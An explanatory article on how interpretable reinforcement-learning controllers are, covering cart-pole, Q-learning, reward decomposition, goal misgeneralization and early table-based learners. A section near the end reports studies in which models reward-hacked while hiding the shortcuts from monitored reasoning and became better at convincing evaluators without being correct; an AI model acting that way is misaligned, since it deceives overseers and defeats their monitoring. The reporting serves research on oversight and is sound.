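# Interpretability of reinforcement learning and its use in controlling physical systems

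## Reinforcement learning, control loops and the meanings of "interpretable"

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trying actions and receiving a number, the reward, after each one. Its designers choose the reward so that a high total means the program has done its job well, such as keeping a building at the right temperature with little electricity or making a robot arm place parts without dropping them. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, traces the name to experimental psychology, where reinforcement means an event that makes an animal's response more likely to recur in the same situation. Engineers have applied the idea to physical machinery since the 1960s. Much recent work uses deep reinforcement learning, in which multi-layer neural networks choose the actions. A person learns very little about what such a network will do by reading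 its parameters.

Whether a controller of this kind is easier to understand than other products of machine learning depends on which part of it one examines and what one means by understanding it.

### The loop of state, action and reward

At each time step, the learner receives the state, which is a set of measurements describing the system at that moment, and chooses an action. One step later it receives a reward and a new state, which both depend on the previous state and action, usually with some randomness. The standard theory of Markov decision processes assumes that the current state contains as much information about what comes next as the entire history would. A still photograph of a swinging pendulum doesn't satisfy this assumption because it doesn't show which way the pendulum is moving, so the state must include velocity as well as position.

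The field's favourite small example is a pole hinged to the top of a wheeled cart. The cart runs along a short straight track, and the controller has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right. Anderson (1987), in *Strategy Learning with Multilayer Connectionist Representations*, described the state with four numbers:

- the position of the cart on the track, in metres
- the velocity of the cart, in metres per second
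- the angle between the pole and the vertical, in degrees
- the angular velocity of the pole, in degrees per second

At every step the controller pushes the cart with a fixed force to one side or the other. The reward is 0 until the pole tips more than 12 degrees or the cart strays more than 2.4 metres from the centre, when the reward is −1 and the attempt ends. In Anderson's simulation, random pushes kept the pole up for about 12 steps. By the end of training, after roughly 8,000 failures, a small two-layer neural network averaged about 120,000 steps, or some 24 minutes of simulated time. A widely used software version, the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, keeps the same four measurements and the same limits but gives a reward of +1 for every step survived, up to 500 steps.

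The rule that turns a state into an action is the policy, which engineers would simply call the controller. In general a policy π assigns a probability to each action in each state, though many controllers put all the probability on one action. What the learner tries to make large is the return, a weighted sum of the rewards still to come:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. As γ approaches 1, distant rewards count for more. A steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99, so γ roughly sets how many steps ahead matter.

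Two further quantities estimate the return before it arrives. The value function V gives the return to expect from a state, and the Q-function gives the return to expect from a particular action in that state:

V(s) = expected return, starting in state s and following π

Q(s, a) = expected return, taking action a in state s and following π afterwards

With Anderson's reward, the value function in effect measures how close the next failure is. If the pole is certain to fall K steps from now, the return is −γ^(K − 1). Anderson used a discount factor γ of 0.9, so the return is −1 when the fall is one step away, about −0.39 at ten steps and about −0.006 at fifty.

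Once the learner has good Q-values, it can choose the action with the highest one, without using a model of the cart or looking ahead. If it had only V, it would need a model to work out where each push leads.

Q-learning, an algorithm that Watkins proposed in 1989, estimates these values from experience. Suppose the learner takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. It then changes one number:

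new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ × (highest Q-value in s′) − Q(s, a) ]

The step size α is a small positive number. The bracket is the value implied by one more step of experience minus the current estimate. Suppose the pole leans three degrees to the right and is still tipping, and the current estimate for pushing right is −0.50. The controller pushes right and the pole stays up, so r = 0. In the new state, the higher of the two estimates is −0.30. The bracket is then 0 + 0.9 × (−0.30) + 0.50 = 0.23. With α = 0.1, the estimate rises by 0.023 to −0.477, so the push is now rated slightly less dangerous. If the pole had fallen, r would have been −1 with no next state to count, and the estimate would have dropped to −0.55.

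In the simplest version, the learner keeps these estimates in a table with one entry for every pair of state and action. As Barto sets out, the table converges to the Q-function of the best possible policy, provided that α shrinks at a suitable rate and the learner keeps trying every action in every state. The second condition requires exploration, which means deliberately choosing actions that look inferior to find out whether they are. Many problems have too many states for a table. Backgammon has more than 10²⁰, and four continuous measurements on a cart can take infinitely many values. Function approximation replaces the table with a formula or network whose adjustable parameters produce an estimate for any state. The convergence guarantee then no longer holds in general, and theorists have constructed cases in which Q-learning with function approximation fails to converge.

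Some methods store no policy and choose each action from the Q-values. Actor-critic methods store a separate policy and value function, and use the value function to judge the policy's actions. The method therefore determines how many components there are to examine when trying to understand a controller.

### What a physical system adds

In a cyber-physical system, software senses and acts on physical machinery in a continuous loop. Lee stresses in *Cyber Physical Systems* (2008) that the computation and the physical process change each other. The glossary entry *cyber physical systems* from NIST, the US standards institute, likewise attributes such a system's behaviour to its physical parts as much as its computational ones. Power grids, cars, chemical plants and heating systems are all examples. A physical cart balancing a pole is another, although nearly all published cart-pole experiments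 are simulated.

The most obvious difference from a game like chess is that a physical system, such as a falling pole, keeps changing while the program calculates. Lee points out that a program can compute exactly what its author specified and still fail because the answer came too late. Common programming languages have no way to state the deadline. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) puts the interval between decisions at milliseconds for a robot and up to minutes for a building's controls. Brakes and valves also respond late, so the effect of an action may show up several measurements afterwards.

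Sensors are also noisy, and for some things no sensor exists. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues give the examples of wear on motors and joints and build-up inside pipes. As a pump loses efficiency, the same command in what looks like the same state begins to produce a different result. The formulas above assume that the state contains everything relevant, which is only approximately true in a plant.

Failures can also do damage. Anderson's 8,000 falls were harmless because the simulation restarted after each one, but almost every physical system can damage itself or its surroundings. There is usually only one such system, so the learner has to explore on the same machine that has to keep working. Logs from a well-run plant can't replace this exploration, because they contain very few of the dangerous states that matter most for training a new controller. In *An empirical investigation of the challenges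 of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) added combinations of such difficulties to standard simulated tasks and found that two leading algorithms failed quickly even when the disturbances were mild.

That paper lists nine obstacles to real-world use, the last of which is giving system operators explainable policies. It supplies a formal definition and a set of test environments for the other eight, but neither for explainability. The earlier paper had proposed asking people to judge the explanations. This probably reflects the field, where everyone agrees that operators need to understand the controller but there is no agreed definition of what counts as understanding it.

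### Several meanings of "interpretable"

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton complained that researchers call their models interpretable without saying in what sense, and distinguished the different senses. The article concerns supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples to predict the right output, but the distinctions also apply to controllers with little difficulty.

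A model is simulatable if a person can take in the whole of it at once, which in practice means working through every calculation from the inputs and parameters to the output in a reasonable time. A linear policy for the cart and pole is easily simulatable. It multiplies each of the four measurements by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and pushes right if the sum is positive. Anderson observed that a policy of roughly this form is enough to balance the pole, although a useful value function, which estimates how well things are going, has to be nonlinear for the same task. Simulatability depends on both the size of the model and the work needed for a single output, and researchers have devised countable proxies for each. A large model may need little work per output. For example, a decision tree with thousands of branches may need only ten comparisons to reach any one decision. No family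 of models is inherently simulatable. Lipton notes that a deep enough tree or a long enough list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

Decomposability requires only that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive meaning, even if there are too many of them to hold in mind together. In the linear policy, the weight on the pole's angle determines how strongly a lean to the right counts in favour of a push to the right. Weights lose this intuitive meaning if the inputs are obscure combinations of raw measurements. Even a model that seems decomposable can mislead. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Similarly, the weight on the angle in a controller means little without the weight on the angular velocity.

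Algorithmic transparency means that people understand the properties of the training procedure, such as whether it converges and to what, rather than what the procedure produces. Q-learning with a table is well understood in this sense, while the training of deep networks is poorly understood. But a convergence proof does not make the resulting table easy to interpret, because someone may still have to read a million entries.

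All of these concern the model itself. A different approach leaves the model unchanged and explains it after training (post hoc). Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, reserve "interpretability" for a property of the model and "explainability" for the post-hoc operation. Other authors use the two words interchangeably, so it helps to check which meaning is intended.

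Anderson's paper contains a small early example of post-hoc explanation. After training the network, Anderson plotted its outputs and summarized them as rules: if the pole is falling to the right, push right; if it is a little to the left of vertical and moving up, push right. These rules are easy to follow, but Anderson notes that they are crude approximations because they leave out how the angle and angular velocity interact. Rules that included this interaction would need exact numerical conditions and be harder to understand. The network itself continued to control the cart. An explanation's fidelity is how closely it matches the policy it describes, and a post-hoc explanation can sound sensible while having very little fidelity. Lipton describes a system by Krening and colleagues in which one model learned to act by reinforcement learning and a second learned to describe its strategy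 in words. The second model was trained on explanations from human players, so its output could be plausible without faithfully explaining why the first model acted. Post-hoc explanation is attractive because it leaves the opaque policy unchanged and so does not reduce performance.

Reinforcement learning also has more parts to interpret than a classifier does. Glanois and colleagues divide interpretability into three areas: the inputs, the models of transition and reward (what happens after an action, and what counts as good), and the decision-making (the policy and the value function). They argue that asking whether a whole system is simulatable reveals little, and that it is better to ask about each part. Suppose a camera films the cart, a neural network turns each image into the four measurements, and a linear rule determines the push. The decision rule is as simple as before and the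 reward can be stated in a sentence, but the perception is opaque. If the pole falls because the network's estimate of its angle was wrong in poor light, reading the rule will not reveal the cause.

Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes a controller's overall behaviour, while a local one explains a single decision, usually by identifying the few inputs that mattered most. Jha (2021), in *An Overview on the Explainability of Cyber-Physical Systems*, reports that local explanations tend to show more clearly what each input contributed but are narrower in scope. Lipton warns that the regions highlighted to explain an image classifier's output may look very different after a change to a single pixel. Control adds another difficulty because failures can develop over many decisions, as when a pole falls after a series of pushes that may each have looked reasonable. Jha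 finds that the common explanation methods convey behaviour over continuous time poorly.

### Who needs to understand a controller

What counts as a good explanation depends on who is asking. Glanois and colleagues acknowledge this, and take the system designer's point of view for most of their survey. Designers want to find and fix faults, so they need to know whether the policy relies on something meaningful, such as how fast the pole is tipping, or on an accident of the training set-up that will be absent in use. They have access to everything, including the parameters, the training runs and the reward, and can accept a technical answer.

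Operators supervise a controller that someone else built. When it does something odd, they have to decide, sometimes quickly, whether it has found a better way of running the plant or has gone wrong. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues say that the owners and operators of real systems want reassurance about what the controller is aiming at and, after an error, an explanation of its cause. Lipton's discussion of trust suggests that it could also help them to know which cases the controller gets wrong. Handing over control loses little if the controller errs only where a person would too, but errors a person would not make are a continuing reason to keep someone watching. Explanations often serve operators badly because, as Jha notes, most reflect the developers' own idea of a good explanation.

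An assessor has to approve or reject the controller before it runs. Local explanations are of limited help, because even satisfactory explanations of a thousand actions do not cover an action that nobody examined. The assessor needs a claim that covers every state the system might reach and stays true after approval. This requirement can be very strict in aviation. According to Lee, the maker of an aircraft with electronic flight controls has to buy a fifty-year supply of microprocessors at once, all from the same production line, because a different chip could alter the software's timing and force the company to repeat the validation and certification. A controller that keeps learning in service changes its own policy, which is a much larger change than replacing a chip.

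## What reinforcement learning shows openly that other machine learning does not

An engineer who takes over a controller trained by reinforcement learning usually receives the reward formula along with the policy, often a value function, and in many cases the simulator used for training. Someone who takes over an image classifier gets the network and perhaps the training images. This difference is the best argument for calling reinforcement learning more transparent than other machine learning. The strength of the argument depends on how closely the reward and the values match what the trained policy does.

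### What the designers write down

The designer of a controller for a building's cooling system might set the reward for each five-minute step to minus the euros spent on electricity, minus one euro for every degree by which the warmest room exceeds 24 °C. A facilities manager who knows nothing about neural networks can read this reward and object to it before training starts, perhaps because one euro per degree is too little to stop the controller from letting rooms overheat whenever electricity is expensive.

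Supervised learning also has a formula, the loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels. The same loss can be used to recognize tumours or cats. The system's purpose lies in the labels, which may be a million separate human judgements that nobody will ever read through. Unsupervised learning looks for structure in unlabelled data, for example by grouping similar customers. Its formula favours tight groups but doesn't specify what the groups are for. Language models first learn to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. This objective fits on one line, but a reader can infer almost nothing from it about how the model will answer a question.

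Developers then train language models further, partly by reinforcement learning. If the reward comes from running a program against tests, it is about as readable as the cooling reward. If it comes from a second neural network that has learned to predict which answers people prefer, the reward is a black box. How readable a reward is therefore depends on whether the designers can measure what they want. Physical control is a favourable case because instruments can measure temperature, pressure and energy use.

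The value function has the same units as the reward. In the cooling example, a value of −40 means about 40 euros' worth of electricity and discomfort still to come, with later costs discounted. An activation of 3.7 inside an image classifier has no such units. The classifier's final output is a fairer comparison, since a probability of 0.9 has a plain meaning that anyone can test by checking whether nine in ten such cases turn out right. However, it is the probability that the label is correct, and does not predict what happens if somebody acts on that label.

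An engineer can also test the values by starting the simulator in a given state, running the policy a thousand times and comparing the average return with V. They can stop the simulator just before an odd action, force a different one and watch what follows. Rerunning a classifier on altered inputs is just as easy, but it shows only how the output changes, because the output does not act on anything. A language model's output does affect the person reading it, but nobody has a faithful simulator of how that person will respond.

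| Kind of training | What the designers write down | What the numbers inside or at the output mean | What a replay can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | A reward, usually specific to the task | Values: expected future reward | Consequences of an action, as far as the simulator is accurate |
| Supervised learning | A generic loss, plus labels | Inside: usually nothing obvious. Output: often a probability | How the output changes with the input |
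| Unsupervised learning | A measure of fit or similarity | Groups or codes that people name afterwards | How the grouping changes with the data |
| Language-model training | Next-word prediction, then a mixture of rewards | Probabilities of the next word | Alternative answers, but not how a reader would respond |

This comparison makes reinforcement learning look somewhat more open than it is. Some methods store no value function, some controllers learn from logs or on the real machine rather than in a simulator, and a simulator of a plant becomes less accurate as the plant ages.

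### Delayed consequences and self-made data

Bekkemoen (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, reviewed 189 studies and argued that the field needs its own explanation methods. Those made for supervised learning cannot account for rewards that may arrive long after the actions that earned them, or for how an action affects which situations come next.

Suppose the cooling controller runs the chillers at four in the morning in an empty building. A method designed for classifiers would report which measurements at that moment mattered most, probably the clock and the electricity price. This is correct but doesn't explain why the controller cools an empty building. It does so because electricity will cost three times as much in the afternoon, when the concrete floors will still be cold. The reason also depends on what the controller will do in the afternoon, because Q(s, a) is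 defined as the value of taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. Justifying one action therefore relies on the rest of the policy. If an engineer overrides the controller every afternoon, the night-time cooling wastes money, even if conditions at night are the same.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by what they try to explain: the whole policy, a particular sequence of interactions, or one action in one situation. A classifier has rough equivalents of the whole policy and the single action but not of the sequence, which is where a plant's operators are most likely to notice that something has gone wrong.

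The training data are harder to inspect as well. A supervised learner's dataset exists before training, so an auditor can inspect it and find, for example, that it contains few photographs taken at night. A reinforcement learner produces its data by acting, and the data change as the policy changes. If a few early accidents make some states look bad, the learner may avoid them and never collect the data that would correct its estimate. Two training runs with the same reward but different random numbers can therefore end with different data and different policies. Engineers can log all the data, but they can learn little from the log about states that the policy learned to avoid.

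### Policies that pursue something other than their reward

The more serious objection is that even a correct, clearly written reward may not describe what the trained policy does. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes goal misspecification, in which the objective that developers provide is an imperfect stand-in for what they want, from goal misgeneralization, in which the system draws the wrong general lesson from its training. The one-euro penalty for overheating would be an example of misspecification, and a careful reader might catch it. But no one can detect misgeneralization by reading the reward, because the reward itself is correct.

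*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations, which remain the standard examples. One of them uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. The coin yields a reward of 10 and everything else yields 0. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The levels varied in every other respect, and the trained network handled new ones well. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the character still ran competently to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin on the way.

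"Goal" here means the reward function that best fits the behaviour, and it need not correspond to anything inside the network. "Reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on every training level, so nothing in training favoured the intended goal. Going right was presumably easier to learn. When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the failure became much rarer.

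Other experiments in the paper show confusions that don't involve position. In one maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line. When it was then given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time, so it had generalized by colour instead of shape. In another maze, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It was trained with twice as many chests as keys. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

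To separate these cases from plain incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an observed path, τ. One treats the system as an "agent" that acts to obtain some reward R, and the other treats it as a "device" that follows some fixed rule d:

p_agent(τ) = Σ over R of p(τ | R) × prior(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ over d of p(τ | d) × prior(d)

A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in the new setting while the agent explanation fits its paths better than the alternative. In a small grid world, a path leading reliably to the goal's old location had a probability of 0.9999 of coming from an agent, compared with 0.07 for a path that got stuck after the starting point moved. The calculation can also rank the rewards that the policy might be pursuing. That ranking would be a useful explanation, but the calculation becomes intractable in anything much larger than a grid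 world. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that the definition of goal misgeneralization doesn't specify what counts as low reward.

The most awkward result for interpretability is that the CoinRun agent's policy and value function, which were separate because it used an actor-critic method, learned different things. Langosco and colleagues measured the value function's output on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The output was much higher at the end of the level, and the coin had no discernible effect. They then made the end wall permeable. The estimated value peaked just to the left of the wall, so a policy that followed the value function would have stopped there. But in all 114 cases in which the agent reached a wall, it walked through and carried on. The reward was for the coin, the value function had learned to rate the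 wall highly, and the policy had learned to go right. Predictions of the agent's behaviour based on either the reward or the value function would have been wrong.

Later work has clarified how much variety in training prevents this. In a replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), placing coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere. But *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows why a small amount of variety may not be enough. Suppose a mouse is trained in mazes where the cheese usually lies in the top left corner, and going to the corner is wrong in a fraction α of them. If the return in every maze is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 in each of those mazes and nothing in the others,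 so its average return is at most α below the best achievable. With α = 0.01, training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may therefore stop at this policy.

In their experiments, standard training on a fixed mixture of mazes failed in two of three environments until about 10% of the mazes distinguished the two goals. In the third environment, 1% was enough. They also tested methods that concentrate on mazes with high regret, meaning the shortfall between the policy's return and the best possible return in that maze. A policy that ignores the cheese has high regret in mazes where the cheese has moved, so those mazes come up more often in training. In theory this removes the problem, and the methods did help at proportions where standard training failed, but each still failed when the distinguishing mazes became rare enough. In the environment with keys and chests, one version did worse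 than standard training because it estimated regret badly. Both approaches assume that the reward is correct in the rare mazes and that the trainers can produce them.

Researchers still can't tell from the training set-up what goal an agent will learn. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as a prediction problem, using agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each tested in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. The problem also occurs outside reinforcement learning. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a model trained on labels to tell correct code from incorrect code. Even if every label is right, the model may learn to predict what the human labeller would say instead of whether the code is correct, and the two differ only on code that would fool the labeller.

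The written reward can still help operators detect a misgeneralized goal. Langosco and colleagues point out that a system with such a goal scores poorly on the reward, whereas a system exploiting a badly specified reward scores highly. If operators can compute the reward from a plant's meters, they can keep doing so after training and treat a sudden fall as an alarm. The alarm comes only after the system has acted on the wrong goal, and it will miss every fault in the reward itself.

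### Splitting the Q-function by reward component

Reward decomposition partly addresses the difficulty of explaining actions by their distant effects. Many rewards are sums of several terms. The method uses a separate Q-function for each term, and their estimates show which kind of future reward an action is expected to bring.

The cart and pole provide an example, because Anderson's reward of −1 covers two different failures. Call the part for a fallen pole r_pole and the part for a cart that strays too far r_track. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so for any fixed policy:

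Q(s, a) = Q_pole(s, a) + Q_track(s, a)

Suppose that the cart is near the right-hand end of the track and the pole leans to the right. Pushing right brings the cart back under the pole but also closer to the limit. Invented but plausible estimates might be:

| Action | Q_pole | Q_track | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push left | −0.42 | −0.05 | −0.47 |
| Push right | −0.10 | −0.30 | −0.40 |

The controller pushes right, which is better by 0.32 for the pole but worse by 0.25 for the track. The totals alone would hide this conflict and show only that the two actions score nearly the same. An operator who sees the components knows what the controller is trading off and that a slightly different position on the track could reverse the decision.

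Learning the components requires some care. After moving from s to s′, the learner updates each one with its own share of the reward, but both updates must use the same next action, a*, which is the action with the highest total Q in s′:

new Q_pole(s, a) = Q_pole(s, a) + α [ r_pole + γ × Q_pole(s′, a*) − Q_pole(s, a) ]

and likewise for Q_track. If each component used its own favourite action, the sum would be too optimistic. In the state above, the best action for the pole has a value of −0.10 and the best for the track has a value of −0.05, which add up to −0.15. No single push achieves that, because one requires pushing right and the other pushing left. The best available total is −0.40.

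The components can also be used to estimate how different priorities would change the controller's choice. If running off the track mattered twice as much, pushing left would score −0.52 and pushing right −0.70, so the choice would change. These scores are approximate because both components are calculated as if the controller follows its old policy afterwards. Saulières mentions work by Rietz and colleagues that combines decomposition with a hierarchical policy, in which a high-level policy chooses sub-tasks and low-level policies carry them out. An observer can then see both the current sub-task and the reasons for a particular action.

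Decomposition separates expected future reward by type but not by time. For the cooling controller at four in the morning, it might show that running the chillers saves nine euros of electricity overall, but not that this means spending six euros now and saving fifteen after lunch. It also explains only the preferences in the Q-functions, which may be inaccurate when they are neural networks, and which the policy in an actor-critic system may not follow. Decomposition could be badly misleading in CoinRun, where the only reward is for the coin. A display of the value estimates would label a number "expected reward from the coin" even though that number depended on the wall.

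### What the labels contribute

In the essay *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that such labels can make a model seem better understood than it is. Wentworth's example is a small causal diagram in which the season affects both rain and a sprinkler, either of these can wet the pavement, and wetness makes it slippery. The mathematics does not depend on the words that make the diagram seem very easy to interpret. If "rain" and "sprinkler" are replaced with random strings, the model behaves exactly as before, but the reader has no idea what it is about. Wentworth holds that interpreting a model means connecting its internal quantities to things in the world, and proposes testing this by removing the labels and trying to work out again what each part stands for. On this view, a node labelled "tree" in a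 causal model is no better understood than a neuron in a network, and the label is harmful because it makes people think otherwise.

A reviewer's reply to the essay accepts the main point but objects to the title. The reviewer argues that a probabilistic model with 5 parameters is obviously easier to interpret than a neural network with 5,000, with or without labels, but that if the counts are a trillion and a quadrillion, neither model is interpretable and the difference hardly matters. This seems right, and the linear controller for the cart supports it. If the names of its four inputs were removed, an engineer could recover them in a few minutes by moving the cart by hand and watching which number changed.

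Some parts of a reinforcement learner do better on Wentworth's test than others. The reward does well if its inputs come from instruments, because an engineer can check the "electricity cost" term against the bill. The value function does better than a typical hidden unit because its label implies a testable prediction. V(s) is supposed to equal the average return from s, which an engineer can check with a thousand simulated runs. Moving the coin in CoinRun was such a check, and the label failed it. No comparable check exists for the units inside the network that computes V. The name "value function" describes what the output should be, but not how the network computes it or which features of the input it uses.

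### How a policy was trained and what form it has

The training method determines whether there is a reward to read and perhaps a value function to test, but whether a person can follow the policy itself depends on the policy's form. People arguing over whether reinforcement learning is interpretable often confuse the two. Both reinforcement learning and supervised learning can produce a linear rule with four weights or a network with millions. Saulières lists 54 works that learn or structure a reinforcement learning policy to be understandable in itself, for example as a decision tree, an equation or a program.

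A recent controller for a simulated nuclear reactor separates the two questions because it is a neural network trained without a reward. *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning* (Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis, 2026) presents it as a faster way to adjust a pressurized water reactor's output to the demands of the grid. The controller adds boron, which absorbs neutrons, or dilutes it. A conventional program already does the job well. At each step, it uses equations for the reactor's physics to search for the commands that minimize how far the distribution of power between the top and bottom of the core will depart from a reference over the period ahead, then applies them. A strict safety limit applies to the same quantity. The search is slow, taking about six minutes of computing for 48 simulated hours.

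The researchers recorded roughly 80,000 situations with the optimizer's commands and trained networks to reproduce those commands, which is ordinary supervised learning. They then ran each network in the simulator and added 100 trajectories to the training data, so even in this supervised setup the network's behaviour affected its training data. Their preferred design has separate encoders for slow variables such as boron and xenon concentrations, fast variables such as local power, and outside inputs such as demand. A final block combines the three encoders' outputs into a command.

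The networks were about seventeen times as fast as the optimizer, but the best version violated the safety limit in 2.2% of 1,000 test runs, and the others in 4.7% to 7.8%. How closely a network matched the optimizer was a poor guide to its safety. The version that copied the commands most accurately and came nearest to the lowest possible cost violated the limit about twice as often as a slightly less accurate one. The researchers therefore recommend using the network only to supply the optimizer's first guess. When the preferred design did this, every run stayed within the limit and the computation was still about 15% faster on average.

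Beja-Battais and colleagues also describe the preferred design as more interpretable. Their evidence is a sensitivity analysis, which measures how strongly each internal code responds to each input and how strongly the command responds to each code. Boron concentration and the fast variables explain most of the output, which agrees with the physics, since the commands act directly on boron and the cost depends only on the fast variables. This gives some reassurance that the network relies on sensible inputs. It would not let an operator predict the next command, and the researchers did no tests with operators.

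Training the same network by reinforcement learning would not have made its policy easier to read. It would have trained the network to minimize the written cost directly, instead of copying a program that did so. The imitating network contains no estimate of what will happen next, whereas reinforcement learning might have added a value function that an engineer could check for signs of an approaching violation.

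### When reward makes a system harder to read

The reward can help a reader understand a system, though it doesn't always, and it can also damage other evidence about what the system is doing. The clearest case comes from language models, which often write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this text to look for reward hacking, where a model takes a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the intended work, such as writing a program that passes the tests but does nothing else.

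A passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), reproduced in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates what happens when training puts pressure directly on a model's written reasoning. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, vocabulary related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, talk about hacking stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in the first run.

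Ordinary reinforcement learning probably explains this. A model penalized for mentioning shortcuts can either stop taking them or stop mentioning them, and the second may be easier to learn.

A penalty may have this effect even if it doesn't target the content of the reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments with openly available models and a common penalty that keeps a model's outputs statistically close to those it gave before training. With the penalty, models learned to hack while writing as if they were solving the problem properly. Developers want to identify such pressures before they do harm, and Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a framework for measuring which parts of a training process make a given trait more common.

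A typical plant controller writes no reasoning that training could make misleading. The risk would arise if engineers added a module to explain the controller's actions to operators and trained that module on the operators' approval. In one experiment described in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training on human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often.

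## Lookup tables: the first learned controllers

The first controllers to learn by trial and error stored their policies in tables, with one entry for each possible situation. Anyone can look up what such a controller will do in a given situation and, in some designs, what experience led to that choice of action. Understanding the whole table is harder, and quickly becomes impossible as the number of measurements grows.

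### A table made of matchboxes

Around 1961, the British computer scientist Donald Michie built a learning machine from matchboxes and coloured beads. MENACE, the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine, played noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) and always moved first. In *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (1963), Michie counted 287 positions that the opening player can face, treating symmetrical positions as one. Chalkdust's *Menace*, a later popular account, gives 304. Each position had its own matchbox with a drawing of the board on the front, and each colour of bead inside stood for one possible move.

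The operator found the machine's move by picking out the box for the current position, shaking it and tilting it forward. A V-shaped partition caught the first bead to roll down, and the bead's colour determined which square to play. If the machine lost, the operator removed the chosen bead from each of the three or four boxes used in the game. After a draw, the operator added one bead of the chosen colour to each of these boxes, and after a win, three.

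The opening box started with four beads for each of three moves (corner, side and centre), so each move had a probability of 4/12, or 33%. A win after a corner opening raised the probability of that opening to 7/15, or 47%, while a defeat lowered it to 3/11, or 27%. Boxes for the machine's fourth move started with only one bead of each colour, so a single defeat could eliminate a move for good. Michie wanted late moves to change faster because they are more likely to be responsible for the result.

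The beads in MENACE's boxes are a policy in the strict sense, and a person can read it by counting them. But MENACE had no value function, so someone who finds a box full of white beads can tell that the machine is likely to play the white move, but not whether that move has led to wins or only to a long run of draws.

A readable table can also be wrong. Michie simulated a similar learner on a Pegasus 2 computer against an opponent that moved at random, and neither of two runs reached faultless play. Michie thought the reinforcements were too strong, so the program reached premature conclusions and never entirely got rid of them. A reader of the table would have needed to know the game to spot the bad moves.

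### BOXES and the falling pole

The cart and pole's four measurements vary continuously, so their states can't be listed one by one like the positions in noughts and crosses. Michie and R. A. Chambers dealt with this in their 1968 program BOXES. They set thresholds that divide two of the measurements into five intervals each and the other two into three each, which gives 5 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 225 combinations, or boxes. Each box has a switch set to left or right, and the program treats all states within a box as the same.

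The bookkeeping differs a little between versions. In the one that UNSW's *BOXES Learning to Control a Pole and Cart* sets out, each box stores its switch and a running score for each direction. The score consists of the number of times the program has pushed that way from this box and the total "life" that followed, where the life of a push is the number of steps between it and the end of the attempt. Learning works as follows:

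1. At every step, the program finds the current box, records the time and pushes in the direction of the switch. No switch changes while the pole is up.
2. When the pole falls, the program goes through every box that it entered during the attempt. It multiplies the stored totals by a decay factor, usually around 0.99, so that older experience gradually counts for less.
3. It adds the new lives and the number of new pushes to the totals for the direction it used.
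4. It sets the switch to the direction with the longer average life, or chooses at random if they are equal.

Suppose a box's switch is set to left. Its 20 earlier left pushes have a total life of 2,000 steps, an average of 100, and its 10 right pushes have a total of 980, an average of 98. In the next attempt, the program enters the box at steps 50, 120 and 180, and the pole falls at step 200. The three lives are 150, 80 and 20, or 250 in all. After decay, the left total is 1,980 + 250 = 2,230 over 19.8 + 3 = 22.8 pushes, an average of 97.8. Decay shrinks the total life and the number of right pushes by the same factor, so their average is still 98. The right average is now higher, so the switch flips to right.

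The average life of a push is an estimate of the Q-function for a reward of 1 per step with no discounting, which is the average number of steps the pole stays up after that push. The estimate is crude because the life of a push depends on everything that happens afterwards. A good push has a short life if the pole was already certain to fall, and a bad push can have a long one if it comes early in a long attempt. It takes many attempts for the averages to separate good pushes from bad ones. Rosen, Goodwin and Vidal report in *Learning by State Recurrence Detection* that the original program balanced the pole for 72,000 steps after 600 attempts.

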